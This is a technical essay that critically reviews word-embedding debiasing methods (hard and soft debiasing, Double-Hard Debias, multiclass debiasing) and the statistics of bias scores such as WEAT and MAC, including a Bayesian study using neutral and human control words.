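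The same operation, equalizing, does what its designers want with "babysit". In the Google News vectors, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by a wider margin than for other gendered pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues regard this as a bias specific to "grandmother" that goes beyond the general gender direction, and equalizing removes it. The two cases are mathematically the same, because in both a word is closer to one member of a pair for a reason outside the gender direction. Recognizing that one difference is a stereotype and the other a second meaning requires knowing English.

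Equalizing can also fail when a word belongs to more than one set. The race lists of Manzini and colleagues, which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reprint, put "asian" in three sets: with "black" and "caucasian", with "african" and "caucasian", and with "black" and "white". WEFE's version of the method processes the sets in order and overwrites a word's vector each time the word appears. As a result, "black", "white" and "asian" end up symmetric around one shared point, while "african" and "caucasian" keep their vectors from the second set. A neutralized word such as "criminal" is then equally close to "black" and "white", but not necessarily to "black" and "caucasian", the pair in the title of the paper that introduced the method. The proof that neutral words end up equally close to all members of a set holds only if no later step moves one of those members.

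### Which words did Manzini and colleagues neutralize?

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that control words shifted after the Reddit vectors were debiased. Which row of the table applies depends on whether the method edited "clock" and "dinner" directly or only moved the protected words around them.

Manzini and colleagues describe neutralizing as a step for words that should not contain bias. That could mean almost the whole vocabulary, as it did for Bolukbasi and colleagues, but Manzini's code appears to neutralize a much shorter list. The code's documentation, TManzini's *Debiasing Multiclass Word Embeddings*, describes one command as performing hard religious debiasing "based on attributes in the passed vocab file". That file holds the protected words and the stereotypes, such as "greedy" and "violent".

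The paper's tests fit this reading. To check whether debiasing harmed performance on other language tasks, Manzini and colleagues used only test sentences with at least one word that debiasing had affected. This filter would have been pointless if they had neutralized nearly every word, because nearly every sentence would have qualified.

A third clue comes from *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, in which Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022) applied hard debiasing to vectors from the same Reddit corpus. They explain that debiasing for gender should hardly change the scores for race and religion because the method uses predefined word lists that do not overlap. This explanation holds only if the method does not change words outside the lists.

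This evidence is weaker than code naming the neutralized words would be, but it all supports the same conclusion. If only the listed words changed, hard debiasing left the control words' vectors unchanged, except for any on a stereotype list. The unchanged words' similarities to "muslim" or "she" could change only because equalizing moved those two vectors. A control word's average similarity to a set would then change only by ap, though its similarity to individual protected words could rise or fall.

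Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak do not specify whether the debiasing technique they tested on the Reddit vectors was hard or soft, and Manzini and colleagues published debiased vectors of both kinds. If the tested vectors were soft-debiased, the vectors of the control words themselves changed. Comparing the similarity of "clock" and "garlic" before and after debiasing would settle this, because it stays the same if neither word was edited.

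### Why soft debiasing moves every word

Soft debiasing multiplies every vector by the same matrix T, so the dot product of u and v becomes uᵀTᵀTv. This equals the original dot product for all pairs only if T just rotates or reflects the space. That would also preserve the biased similarities, so a T that reduces bias must do more than rotate or reflect.

The simplest T of this kind shrinks the component along g to a fraction t of its size and leaves everything else unchanged. The formula for two neutralized words still applies, with ab, a² and b² each multiplied by 1 − t². For t = 0.5, the similarity of the first invented pair falls from 0.2 to 0.142, about three quarters of the way to its hard-debiased value. The components of "he" and "she" shrink too, so with the numbers used above their similarity rises from 0.6 to 0.716, whereas equalizing left it at 0.6. For the word with a component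 of 0.1, the gap of 0.06 along the gender direction falls to a quarter of its size before rescaling, because the word and the pronouns each lose half their component.

The real T may also tilt other directions, and no particular word gets special protection. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' example, the vocabulary has 400,000 words, so the table of all similarities has 160 billion entries. (They avoid building it by reducing the problem to 300-by-300 matrices.) The similarity between "clock" and "garlic" is one of those entries and has almost no weight.

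Soft debiasing can change similarities more than hard debiasing does. In the experiments of Manzini and colleagues, soft debiasing raised MAC for race from 0.892 to 0.985, while hard debiasing raised it only to 0.925. For gender, MAC rose from 0.623 to 0.747 with soft debiasing and to 0.700 with hard debiasing. Hard debiasing changed the score more only for religion. After soft debiasing, the race words had an average similarity of 0.015 to the words in the stereotype list, which includes "manager", "teacher" and "farmer". These three words describe people, as most of the race words do, so some similarity would be normal.

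### Word frequency in the gender direction

So far, g has stood for gender alone. If the direction the procedure finds also contains other information, neutralizing removes that information too, so words without any gender lean lose part of their meaning.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, argue that the gender direction partly encodes word frequency. Earlier work had found that common and rare words occupy different regions of an embedding, whatever they mean. To test whether frequency affects the gender direction, Wang and colleagues trained vectors on a billion words of English with GloVe, a program similar in purpose to word2vec. They calculated the difference between the two vectors in each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gendered pairs. Then they sampled the sentences containing "boy" twice, retrained the vectors and compared the new differences with the old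 ones.

The length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman. A change in length alone would not matter much, because a direction has no length. But the angles between boy–girl and the other nine differences also changed more than the angles among those nine. Repeating the experiment with "daughter" gave the same result.

Doubling the sentences changes more than one word's frequency, because it also doubles every other word in them, and "girl" presumably occurs in many sentences with "boy". Retraining alone may also shift vectors slightly, so the 1.8% for man–woman is a rough guide to how much of the 5.8% is background. The experiment is still good evidence that the difference between two gendered words partly reflects how often people write them.

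A small contamination of the gender direction is enough to change the similarity of neutral words. Suppose the direction the procedure finds is mostly gender but has a component of 0.3 along a frequency direction. Two rare words with no gender lean and a frequency component of 0.5 each would then have an apparent gender component of 0.15. If their similarity was 0.2, neutralizing would lower it to 0.182, a loss almost six times the random yardstick.

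Wang and colleagues' remedy is to remove a frequency direction before the gender direction. To find the frequency direction, they took the 500 words that leaned most towards "male" and the 500 that leaned most towards "female". They removed one candidate direction from these words' vectors, applied hard debiasing, and used a clustering program to split the words into two groups. If the groups still matched the original male and female lists, bias remained; a match of 50% would be chance. They repeated this for each of the directions along which the vectors vary most. For 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, removing the second of these directions reduced the match substantially.

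They then measured the effect on a system that works out which noun a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias test includes sentences in which, for example, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed. A biased system does better when the pronoun fits the profession's stereotype. On the first of two sentence types, the gap between the system's scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 29.0 points with the original vectors, 19.7 with hard debiasing and 7.7 with the two-step method. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed (66.5, 66.2 and 66.4).

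The frequency step probably accounts for only part of the narrowing. Wang and colleagues also tried a variant of hard debiasing that neutralizes all words, including gender-specific ones, without a frequency step, and it narrowed the gap to 10.4.

Double-Hard Debias adds a second edit, which subtracts the average vector from every word and then removes one of the directions along which the whole vocabulary varies most. Words have much larger components along such a direction than along a random one, so removing it changes their similarities more. Wang and colleagues count this as an improvement, because earlier researchers had found that removing frequency information helps vectors match human judgements of similarity. Under a control-word test like Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's, the same change would count as a side effect.

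### Gender pairs that disagree

The direction also depends on the words that define it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 320 occupations by replacing one gendered pair with another and checking whether each occupation still leaned the same way. They compared three kinds of score:

- the difference between a word's similarities to the two members of the pair;
- RIPA, which projects the word's vector onto the difference between the pair and does not first rescale the word to length 1;
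- a neighbour score, which counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neutral words lean female and how many lean male.

Agreement among the ten pairs, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.45 for the first score, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbour score. For example, "surgeon" leans male on RIPA with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Switching pairs also changed the size of the scores. Depending on the measure, 66% to 71% of switches moved an occupation's score by more than one standard deviation of the general vocabulary's scores.

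Even capitalisation made a difference. For the first score, kappa between the pair "gal"/"guy" and the pair "Gal"/"Guy" was 0.03, which is close to no agreement. This may be partly because "Guy" is also a first name.

An unstable sign matters because the choice of pair, which few users think about, can determine whether neutralizing raises or lowers a similarity. Suppose that "surgeon" and "nurse" have a similarity of 0.2 and that "nurse" has a component of 0.3. If the chosen pair gives "surgeon" a component of 0.1, neutralizing lowers the similarity to 0.179. If another pair gives it a component of −0.1, neutralizing raises the similarity to 0.242.

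This evidence applies less directly to the usual procedure, which pools ten pairs, because Zhang and colleagues tested the pairs one at a time and pooling should cancel some of the quirks of single pairs. The pairs also agree well on strongly gendered words. When Bolukbasi and colleagues used each pair to sort words that crowd workers had supplied as gendered by definition, accuracy ranged from 75% for Mary and John to 93% for "herself" and "himself". For stereotypes, it ranged from 75% to 91%. The pairs agree much less on words with a weak gender lean. Most neutral words are of this kind, so a larger share of what debiasing removes from them comes from the choice of pairs.

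The defining words for race bring in other meanings more obviously. One set contains "black" and "white", which are also colours, and two contain the names of continents. A direction built from these sets could give "coal" or "monsoon" a race component for reasons unrelated to stereotypes about people.

### Gender, race and religion in one space

If the directions for gender and race overlap, removing one also removes part of the other. Cheng and colleagues looked for this in word2vec vectors trained on the 56 million Reddit sentences that Manzini and colleagues had used. They used two directions for each of gender, race and religion, and measured MAC after various combinations of hard debiasing. The "joint" method in the last column puts the directions for both identities into one subspace and removes them in a single step.

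| Score for | Other identity | No debiasing | Other identity only | Scored identity only | Other identity, then scored one | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Gender | 0.892 | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| Race | Religion | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.925 | 0.889 | 0.940 |
| Religion | Gender | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.941 |
| Religion | Race | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.940 |
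| Gender | Race | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.695 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| Gender | Religion | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.695 | 0.654 | 0.790 |

Debiasing for one identity alone changed the scores for the others by at most 0.002. However, debiasing worked less well on vectors that had already been debiased for another identity. Debiasing for race raised the race score by 0.033 on the original vectors but did not raise it on vectors already debiased for gender. For religion, the gain fell from 0.078 to 0.006.

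When word embeddings are debiased for several identities in sequence, the order affects which identity benefits most. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) reports MAC scores for debiasing religion, race and gender in two different orders. With religion first and race second, religion scored 0.937 and race 0.888. With race first and religion second, race scored 0.929 and religion 0.868. Gender came last both times and scored about 0.655. Someone who debiases for one identity and then another may therefore believe that both edits worked when only the first had much effect.

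Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overlapping subspaces. They reduced the three subspaces to three dimensions, plotted them, and saw that all three intersect, with a smaller angle between gender and race than between gender and religion. The plot is weak evidence because the reduction to three dimensions may have created the intersections. Each subspace is a plane through the origin, and any two such planes in three dimensions share at least a line. In 300 dimensions, two planes can easily share only the origin.

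Overlap also explains the numbers poorly. The printed lists for gender and religion have no words in common. If hard debiasing edits only the listed words, debiasing for gender leaves the religious words and their stereotypes unchanged, so the second pass should reach 0.937, but it reached 0.865. If hard debiasing edits the whole vocabulary, removing gender and then religion should leave much the same space as removing both at once, and the joint method reached 0.941. Some detail of how the second pass handles the vectors, such as its rescaling, seems a more likely cause of the 0.865 result than how the biases are arranged in the embedding space.

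The joint method's formula for a word's component in a subspace assumes that the directions are perpendicular, but Cheng and colleagues stack the directions for each identity and describe no step that makes them so. Where two directions overlap, the formula subtracts the shared part twice, so some of the high joint scores could reflect overcorrection. Joint debiasing for all three identities left race at 0.880, slightly below its score before any debiasing, although the difference was not statistically significant.

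In the lists that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reprint, "manager", "executive" and "doctor" appear among both the gender and the race stereotypes, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues say about the lists. Neutralizing "doctor" for gender changes its vector, and therefore its similarity to every word for race. This could explain the shift of 0.002 in the race score after gender debiasing, but not the equally small shift in the religion score, because the religion list shares no words with the other two.

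## The experiment with neutral and human control words

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak measured the distances from Manzini and colleagues' protected words to control words and to stereotype words, then repeated the measurement on debiased vectors. They identify these as the hard-debiased vectors in the journal version of their study, but not in the 2023 preprint. Before discussing debiasing, they criticize the statistics behind the usual bias scores. An improvement in those scores means little if they exaggerate bias.

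### The objection to averaging before testing

WEAT averages twice, first over the attributes for each protected word and then over the protected words in each group. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that this discards information about sample size and variation. For example, 10 successes out of 20 and 2 out of 4 give the same proportion but are not equally good evidence. Among the words they plotted for "muslim", distances ranged from 0.27 to 1.2, and an average does not show that range.

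To see what noise alone can produce, they simulated data with no bias. They made up sixteen protected words in two groups of eight and gave each word eight distances to attribute set A and eight to set B. They drew all 256 distances from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.08, roughly what they had observed among neutral words. Any gap between the two groups is therefore due to chance.

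They drew one such sample, calculated the WEAT score for every equal split of the sixteen words, and deliberately picked an unusual split with a score of 1.27. Its p-value was 0.0086, which would normally count as good evidence of bias, but a plot of the raw distances showed nothing remarkable except a few outliers. They then generated 10,000 new samples and report that about 38% had a score at least as extreme as 1.27.

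The 38% is almost certainly an error. Under their model, noise gives each word's score a standard deviation of 0.08 × √(2/8) = 0.04. The difference between the averages of two groups of eight words then has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √(2/8) = 0.02. WEAT divides that difference by roughly 0.04, so scores produced by noise have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A score of 1.27 is two and a half standard deviations from zero. An exact calculation gives a 0.8% chance of a score at least that extreme, which agrees with their figure of 0.0086.

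The simulation probably calculated something other than the published WEAT formula. The plot of its scores is further evidence of this, because its axis runs to 5. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* that WEAT always lies between −2 and 2 when the groups are of equal size. The choice of 0.08 cannot be the cause, since WEAT divides by the spread of the data and any value would cancel out.

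With the correct figure, the simulation no longer undermines WEAT's significance test. A test with a 5% threshold should give a false positive in 5% of samples without bias, and a split chosen for being unusual falls in that 5%. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak say that Caliskan and colleagues reported WEAT scores of 1.81 to 2.06 for biased lists, though the upper figure is impossible for groups of equal size. With lists of this size, noise would produce a score of 1.81 about once in 700,000 samples.

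Their tests on the raw distances don't support the argument either. The two groups in the unusual split differed in their distance to set A with a p-value of 0.02, and to set B with a p-value of 0.22. They describe 0.02 as more than ten times the p-value from reshuffling, but it is only about twice as large. WEAT also tests something different, whether the gap for A differs from the gap for B. In this sample the two gaps had opposite signs, so together they are stronger evidence than either is alone.

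Their complaint about the size of the score holds up better. The gap behind the 1.27 is about 0.05, less than the 0.08 by which single distances typically vary. It looks large because WEAT divides it by the standard deviation of averages, which shrinks as the attribute lists get longer. For the same real gap of 0.05, the typical score would be 1.06 with eight words in each attribute set and 1.48 with 25. Schröder and colleagues also found that a change in the spread within the groups can alter the score without making the groups easier to separate.

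According to *The SAME score* (2022), which proposes a replacement for WEAT, high WEAT scores reliably indicate bias and only low ones mislead, because opposite leans within a group can cancel out. This is compatible with the simulation, because a score of 1.27 shows that these sixteen words lean in the measured direction, but not that sixteen other words for the same groups would.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak extend their criticism to MAC without simulating it. The extension is not straightforward, because Manzini and colleagues ran a paired t-test instead of reshuffling words. The t-test compares the same averages before and after debiasing, so a small p-value means that the averages moved consistently. It isn't evidence that the original distances reflected bias.

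### A model with four types of word

In place of a single score, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a statistical model that predicts every individual cosine distance. The prediction depends on the protected word and on which of four types the other word belongs to:

- associated, a stereotype word for the protected word's own group;
- different, a stereotype word for another group;
- human, from the list of ordinary words about people;
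- neutral, from the list that includes "clock" and "garlic".

If the vectors carry a stereotype, associated words should be closer than the other three types. Each protected word w has four average distances, a_w, d_w, h_w and n_w, one for each type. The distance between "muslim" and "clock", for example, follows a normal distribution around n_muslim:

distance ~ Normal(n_muslim, σ)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". The model is hierarchical, which means that the averages for single words are themselves drawn from a distribution shared by all protected words on the list:

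a_w ~ Normal(ā, σ_a)

The same holds for the other three types. The overall averages ā, d̄, h̄ and n̄ show whether stereotype words are closer in general, and the averages for single words show which words are exceptions.

The shared distribution pulls each word's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when there is less data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard deviation is 0.2 for single distances and 0.1 for the averages of protected words, and that the overall average is 0.9. If "muslim" has an observed average of 0.6 over its four associated words, the model estimates 0.75, halfway to the overall average. If the 0.6 came from the 85 human words, the estimate would be 0.61. This guards against reading too much into four words, but it also makes a real stereotype attached to one protected word look weaker in the results than in the raw data.

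A Bayesian model also needs priors, probability distributions that describe what the researchers consider plausible before seeing any data. Here the four overall averages have the same prior, a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3. A mean of 1 assumes no relationship before the data are seen, which is why Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak call their priors slightly sceptical. 99.7% of the prior's probability lies between 0.1 and 1.9, though they mistakenly give this range as −0.2 to 2.2, an arithmetic slip. The standard deviations σ_a, σ_d, σ_h and σ_n have an exponential prior with rate 2, so their expected value is 0.5, which is large for distances that can only run from 0 to 2. They used the same priors for every word list because they had no reason to expect more bias in one than in another.

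The model allows for differences between protected words but not between attribute words. The religion data has 165 stereotype distances but only eleven stereotype words, each appearing fifteen times. If "hairy" is far from all religious vocabulary for some reason specific to that word, the model treats that as fifteen pieces of evidence when there is only one. The intervals for stereotype words are therefore probably too narrow, which matters in a study about false confidence.

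### How to read an 89% interval

A Bayesian model uses the data to produce a posterior distribution for each average, which shows how probable each possible value is. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak summarize this distribution with a highest posterior density interval, the narrowest range that contains a chosen share of the probability. If the 89% interval for a_muslim ran from 0.6 to 0.9, there would be an 89% probability that the average distance lies in that range, provided that the model and priors are sound. An ordinary confidence interval does not support this interpretation, although people often read it that way. The 89% level is arbitrary, and a 95% interval would be wider.

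Such an interval is for an average distance. Individual distances vary far more, so the interval need not contain 89% of them. For individual distances, the model produces wider predictive intervals, which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used to check its fit. On the religion list with the Reddit vectors, about 90% of the actual distances fell inside the 89% predictive intervals and about half fell inside the 50% ones, so the model describes the overall spread well. The predictive intervals were wide because a word's type is a poor predictor of its distance from a given protected word.

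They mostly judged whether two types of word differ by checking whether the intervals overlap, which they admit is crude. Intervals can overlap even when there is a clear difference. For example, if two independent averages are 0.85 and 0.90, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.02, their 89% intervals overlap, yet the probability that the second is really larger is 96%. Calculating the posterior distribution of the difference would avoid this problem. Some of their statements that there is no systematic difference may therefore be too cautious.

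### Distances before debiasing

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to vectors trained on Google News, to GloVe vectors and to Manzini and colleagues' Reddit vectors. They conclude that with word lists this short there is usually no strong reason to claim systematic bias. For religion, a group's own stereotype words were not systematically closer to that group's words than other groups' stereotypes were in any of the three sets, and neutral and human words hardly differed. The same was true for race in the Google and GloVe vectors. In the Reddit vectors, both kinds of control word were clearly further from the race words than the stereotypes were, but a group's own stereotypes still did not clearly differ from those of other groups.

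Gender in the Reddit vectors is the most extreme case. Stereotyped occupations had an average distance of about 0.6 from the gendered words, compared with about 0.9 for both control lists. But occupations stereotyped as male were about as far from the female words as from the male ones. The low MAC score for gender, 0.623, therefore mostly reflects how close occupations are to words such as "she", "uncle" and "father" in general. The human-attribute list was meant to control for all these words referring to people, but it contains many verbs, so it is a poor match for a list of occupations.

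They also tried two of Caliskan and colleagues' original lists, one of which pairs flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words. Associated words were somewhat closer there, but neutral words were only slightly further away, and the human words were the furthest. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak find the position of the human words surprising, but it is less so when the protected words are flowers and insects, since "breakfast" and "birthday" have no special reason to be near "tulip". Few people doubt that English writers associate flowers with pleasant things, so a small difference between associated and neutral words in this model does not mean that an association is missing.

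### Shares before and after debiasing

The clearest before-and-after figures come from a count of individual similarities, not from the model. For each list, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used the original MAC score to calculate 1 − MAC, the average similarity that Manzini and colleagues had treated as a sign of bias. They then counted how many individual similarities were no further from zero than that average, in either direction. The table gives the shares for the Reddit vectors before and after hard debiasing.

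| Protected words | Band | Neutral | Human | Different | Associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | ±0.14 | 56% → 59% | 55% → 59% | 43% → 63% | 36% → 63% |
| Gender | ±0.38 | 96% → 96% | 87% → 92% | 53% → 51% | 47% → 51% |
| Race | ±0.11 | 46% → 48% | 67% → 55% | 39% → 36% | 33% → 38% |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the bands have different widths. For example, a similarity of 0.2 lies inside the band for gender but outside the bands for religion and race. Before debiasing, the shares of neutral words inside the bands were 56%, 96% and 46%. A single normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.18 would give almost the same shares (57%, 96% and 45%). The neutral words' similarities to all three sets of protected words were therefore about equally spread out, and the share for gender is higher only because its band is wider.

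More than half of the neutral similarities for race fell outside the band. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used the control words to show that if words like "garlic" and "pencils" fall outside it that often, doing so is poor evidence of bias. However, the band is two-sided, so it also excludes pairs with strongly negative similarities, such as "bible" and "cheap" at −0.22, which MAC would never count as biased. The figures for words outside the band therefore overstate how often control words look biased by MAC's standard.

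After debiasing, the associated and different shares are identical for religion (63%) and for gender (51%) because of equalizing. "Greedy", for example, now has the same similarity to "jew", "christian" and "muslim", and that value counts once as associated and twice as different. Both columns contain the same values in the same proportions, so their shares must match. The shares differ for race (38% and 36%), where the equality sets overlap.

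The matching shares are therefore good evidence that the vectors went through hard debiasing as published, but they don't measure how well it worked. The levels of the shares are a better guide to that. For religion, stereotype words ended up inside the band slightly more often than neutral words. For gender, about half of the similarities to occupations were still outside the band, compared with 4% for neutral words. Debiasing made occupations equally close to "he" and "she" but did little to make their similarities resemble those of the control words.

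### What the model found for single words

Debiasing the model for religion seems to have had a clear side effect. The averages of all four word types converged near the neutral words' earlier average. The human words moved too, although, as Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak note, they intuitively needed no correction. They must have moved only slightly, however, because they had barely differed from the neutral words to begin with. The shares of human and neutral words inside the band rose by 4 and 3 points, while those of the stereotype words rose by 20 and 27.

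Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also compared each protected word's "associated" words (stereotypes of its own religion) with its "different" words (stereotypes of other religions). After debiasing, the order reversed for "christian" and "jew", with the different words becoming closer than the associated ones. Nothing changed for "muslim", and they conclude that debiasing did not alter the vectors' bias against the word.

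Equalizing offers another explanation for the same pattern. Suppose that after debiasing, each of the three words has an average distance of 0.80 to the Muslim stereotype words and 0.95 to both the Jewish and the Christian ones. The comparison for each protected word then comes out as follows:

| Protected word | Distance to its own stereotype | Distance to the other stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| muslim | 0.80 | 0.95 |
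| jew | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| christian | 0.95 | 0.88 |

"Muslim" is still closest to its own stereotype and the other two have switched, as in the study. Yet in this example all three words are the same distance from any given stereotype, so no religion is treated differently. Comparing one protected word's distances to different stereotypes cannot reveal this. To test for unequal treatment, a researcher would have to hold the stereotype word fixed and compare its distances to "muslim", "christian" and "jew".

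That doesn't make the outcome harmless, because the equal treatment comes partly from moving "jew" and "christian" closer to words such as "violent", which the method's designers did not want. Still, the finding that debiasing left "muslim" unchanged is weaker than it appears.

For gender, debiasing shrank the already small difference between associated and different words by shifting both types together. "Hers" was the only protected word that changed substantially, possibly because "his" usually comes before a noun and "hers" never does, so their vectors differ in more than gender and equalizing them removes more.

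Race produced the most erratic results. The overall averages for associated and different words became equal, which on its own would suggest success. But the change came mainly from "asian" and "asia", for which stereotypes of other groups moved sharply relative to their own. Most other protected words kept the original pattern. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's wording leaves the direction of the shift slightly unclear, but the shares in the table suggest that other groups' stereotypes moved closer, since fewer of them remained inside the band. Repeated equalizing may be the cause, as "asian" appears in three equality sets and "asia" in two. Neither MAC nor WEAT would have shown that the average improved because two words changed abruptly, which is a good reason to inspect words individually.

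### How strong the evidence for side effects is

In the gender controls, the neutral words were almost unchanged, but the share of similarities for human words inside the band rose from 87% to 92%. The share outside it therefore fell by more than a third, from 13% to 8%. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak describe the gender controls as almost unchanged, yet they report a smaller rise of 4 points for religion as a change.

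The largest change in any control group is the fall from 67% to 55% for human words and race. There are ten distinct race words and 85 human words, so if the Reddit vocabulary contains them all, a fall of 12 points means a net loss of about 100 of the 850 pairs. This is the best evidence in the study that debiasing disturbed words it wasn't meant to affect. But we can't tell from the share whether words like "walk" and "dinner" moved closer to the race words or further away, and the two would have different consequences.

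The share of pairs inside a band can also hide large changes in similarity. If "dinner" fell from a similarity of 0.35 with "aunt" to 0.05, the gender figures would not change, because both values lie inside ±0.38. Yet if a neutral word's similarity to "asia" fell from 0.11 to 0.10, it would count as a change. Pairs that enter the band also offset pairs that leave it. In Manzini and colleagues' MAC results for gender, hard debiasing lowered the average similarity between gendered words and occupations from 0.377 to 0.300. The share of these pairs inside the band nevertheless stayed at about half. Unless the two studies scored different vectors, most of the decrease came from pairs that did not cross the edge of the band. The nearly constant 96% for neutral words is therefore weak evidence that their similarities barely changed.

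The study doesn't report how far each control word moved or list the words that moved most. Either would settle this, and the list could also show whether the changes fall on words with some real link to the group, such as "eid". The study gives no uncertainty for the shares, although uncertainty is its main subject. It also has no baseline from removing a random direction, so any edit of this size might cause a change of 3 or 4 points.

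The control words add further doubt because Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak picked them by intuition. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) drew their neutral words at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times in the training text and belong to no other list. Random selection makes it easy to draw a second sample, and the frequency limit keeps out rare words with unreliable vectors.

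Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak want longer lists, and they concede that longer lists would also make the overconfidence of the existing scores less damaging. They argue that the Bayesian model is still informative with the lists now available. A classical alternative, which Kawin Ethayarajh proposed in 2020, would need more than 11,903 data points to support a claim of bias with 95% confidence on the WinoBias data, far more than any existing list provides.

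The before-and-after comparison covers one set of Reddit vectors and one debiasing method. Results before debiasing differed between the Reddit, Google and GloVe vectors, most clearly for race, so there is little reason to assume that debiasing would affect all three the same way. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak call their inspection preliminary. They tested no downstream task and leave for future work whether the distances in their model predict bias in systems that use the vectors.

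## Word similarity, analogies and nearest neighbours after debiasing

Control-word tests cover only words that a researcher picked. Most papers that propose a debiasing method instead use more general tests, which check whether word similarities still agree with human ratings, whether the vectors still solve analogies, and whether words keep their nearest neighbours.

### Agreement with human ratings

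In a word similarity benchmark, people rate how similar the two words in each pair are. The embedding's score is the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities of the same pairs, which measures how closely the two rankings agree. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and papers usually multiply the score by 100.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used two such lists for the Google News vectors: RG, which has 65 pairs, and WS, which has 353. They also ran a set of analogies. Their scores from 2016 barely moved:

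| Test | Original | Hard-debiased | Soft-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

They conclude that debiasing does not degrade performance. The scores do support that for the vectors as a whole, but they would look much the same if a few similarities had changed a lot. The Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

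where n is the number of pairs and d is the gap between a pair's two ranks. Suppose that one of the 65 RG pairs falls ten places out of its correct position, and the ten pairs it passes each shift by one. Σd² grows by 110, and the score drops by only 0.24 points on the scale of the table. On a list of 353 pairs, a single pair can fall fifty places at a cost of less than 0.04 points. "Receptionist" and "softball" lost two thirds of their similarity, but a pair like that would hardly register even if it were on the list.

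Most word pairs will keep their place in the similarity ranking. If 65 pairs have similarities from 0 to 0.8, adjacent pairs differ by about 0.012 on average, while neutralizing two ordinary words typically changes their similarity by only a few thousandths.

Debiasing can also raise scores on word-similarity benchmarks. *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that its method improved agreement with human ratings in every case except word2vec on WS, and calls this "a desirable side-effect". That may well be so, but the improvement also means that similarities between words changed, and an average cannot show which ones.

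The benchmarks can even disagree about whether a method helps or harms. Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020), in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, debiased GloVe vectors for gender, race and religion together and compared three methods:

- HardWEAT removes one blended bias direction from all words outside its lists, then gives the protected words new positions, evenly spaced on circles.
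- SoftWEAT moves only the protected words and their close neighbours away from the stereotype words, by an amount that the user sets.
- Conceptor debiasing dampens the directions along which protected words vary, for every word in the vocabulary.

| Test | Original | HardWEAT | SoftWEAT, full strength | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG | 76.0 | 63.4 | 71.4 | 68.7 |
| WS | 73.8 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
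| MEN | 80.1 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| SimLex | 40.9 | 40.4 | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| SimVerb | 28.7 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 36.8 |
| Analogies | 65 | 64 | 64 | 63 |

HardWEAT's score on SimVerb, which contains only verbs, stayed the same to two decimal places, so removing one direction from almost the whole vocabulary did no measurable harm on that test. The 12.6-point fall on RG probably comes from HardWEAT's other step, which Popović and colleagues acknowledge randomizes the arrangement of the protected words. RG includes words such as "brother" and "boy", and three pairs each falling a little over 40 places in the similarity ranking would be enough to cause the whole drop.

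Conceptor debiasing lost 7 points on RG and gained 8 on SimVerb. Raters for SimLex and SimVerb scored strict similarity rather than association, so a method that weakens loose associations across the vocabulary could do better on these benchmarks and worse on others. Whether the method appears to harm or improve the embeddings therefore depends on which benchmarks a paper reports.

Schlender and Spanakis applied hard debiasing, SoftWEAT and Conceptor debiasing for religion to word2vec, GloVe and ConceptNet vectors. They recommend Conceptor debiasing because it did well on every bias measure. They call for a method that keeps the vectors' "semantic power", but did not measure whether meaning survived. The GloVe results above suggest that Conceptor debiasing has a mixed effect on meaning, though the comparison is rough because Popović and colleagues removed three kinds of bias at once.

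Schlender and Spanakis found that the average similarity between religious words and attribute words on word2vec was 0.118 before debiasing, 0.110 after hard debiasing and 0.004 after conceptor debiasing. Even the original 0.118 was below the 0.13 that Zhang and colleagues found for random pairs, so the religious words were no closer to the attribute words than random words are to each other. A score near zero counts as success on MAC, but it may only mean that similarities fell throughout the vocabulary. Measuring random pairs again after debiasing would show whether they did.

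### Solving analogies

An analogy program calculates king − man + woman and picks the word closest to the result. Each answer is either right or wrong, so small shifts in the word vectors usually don't change the score. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a benchmark of grammatical analogies, such as "good is to better as rough is to rougher", which don't involve gender.

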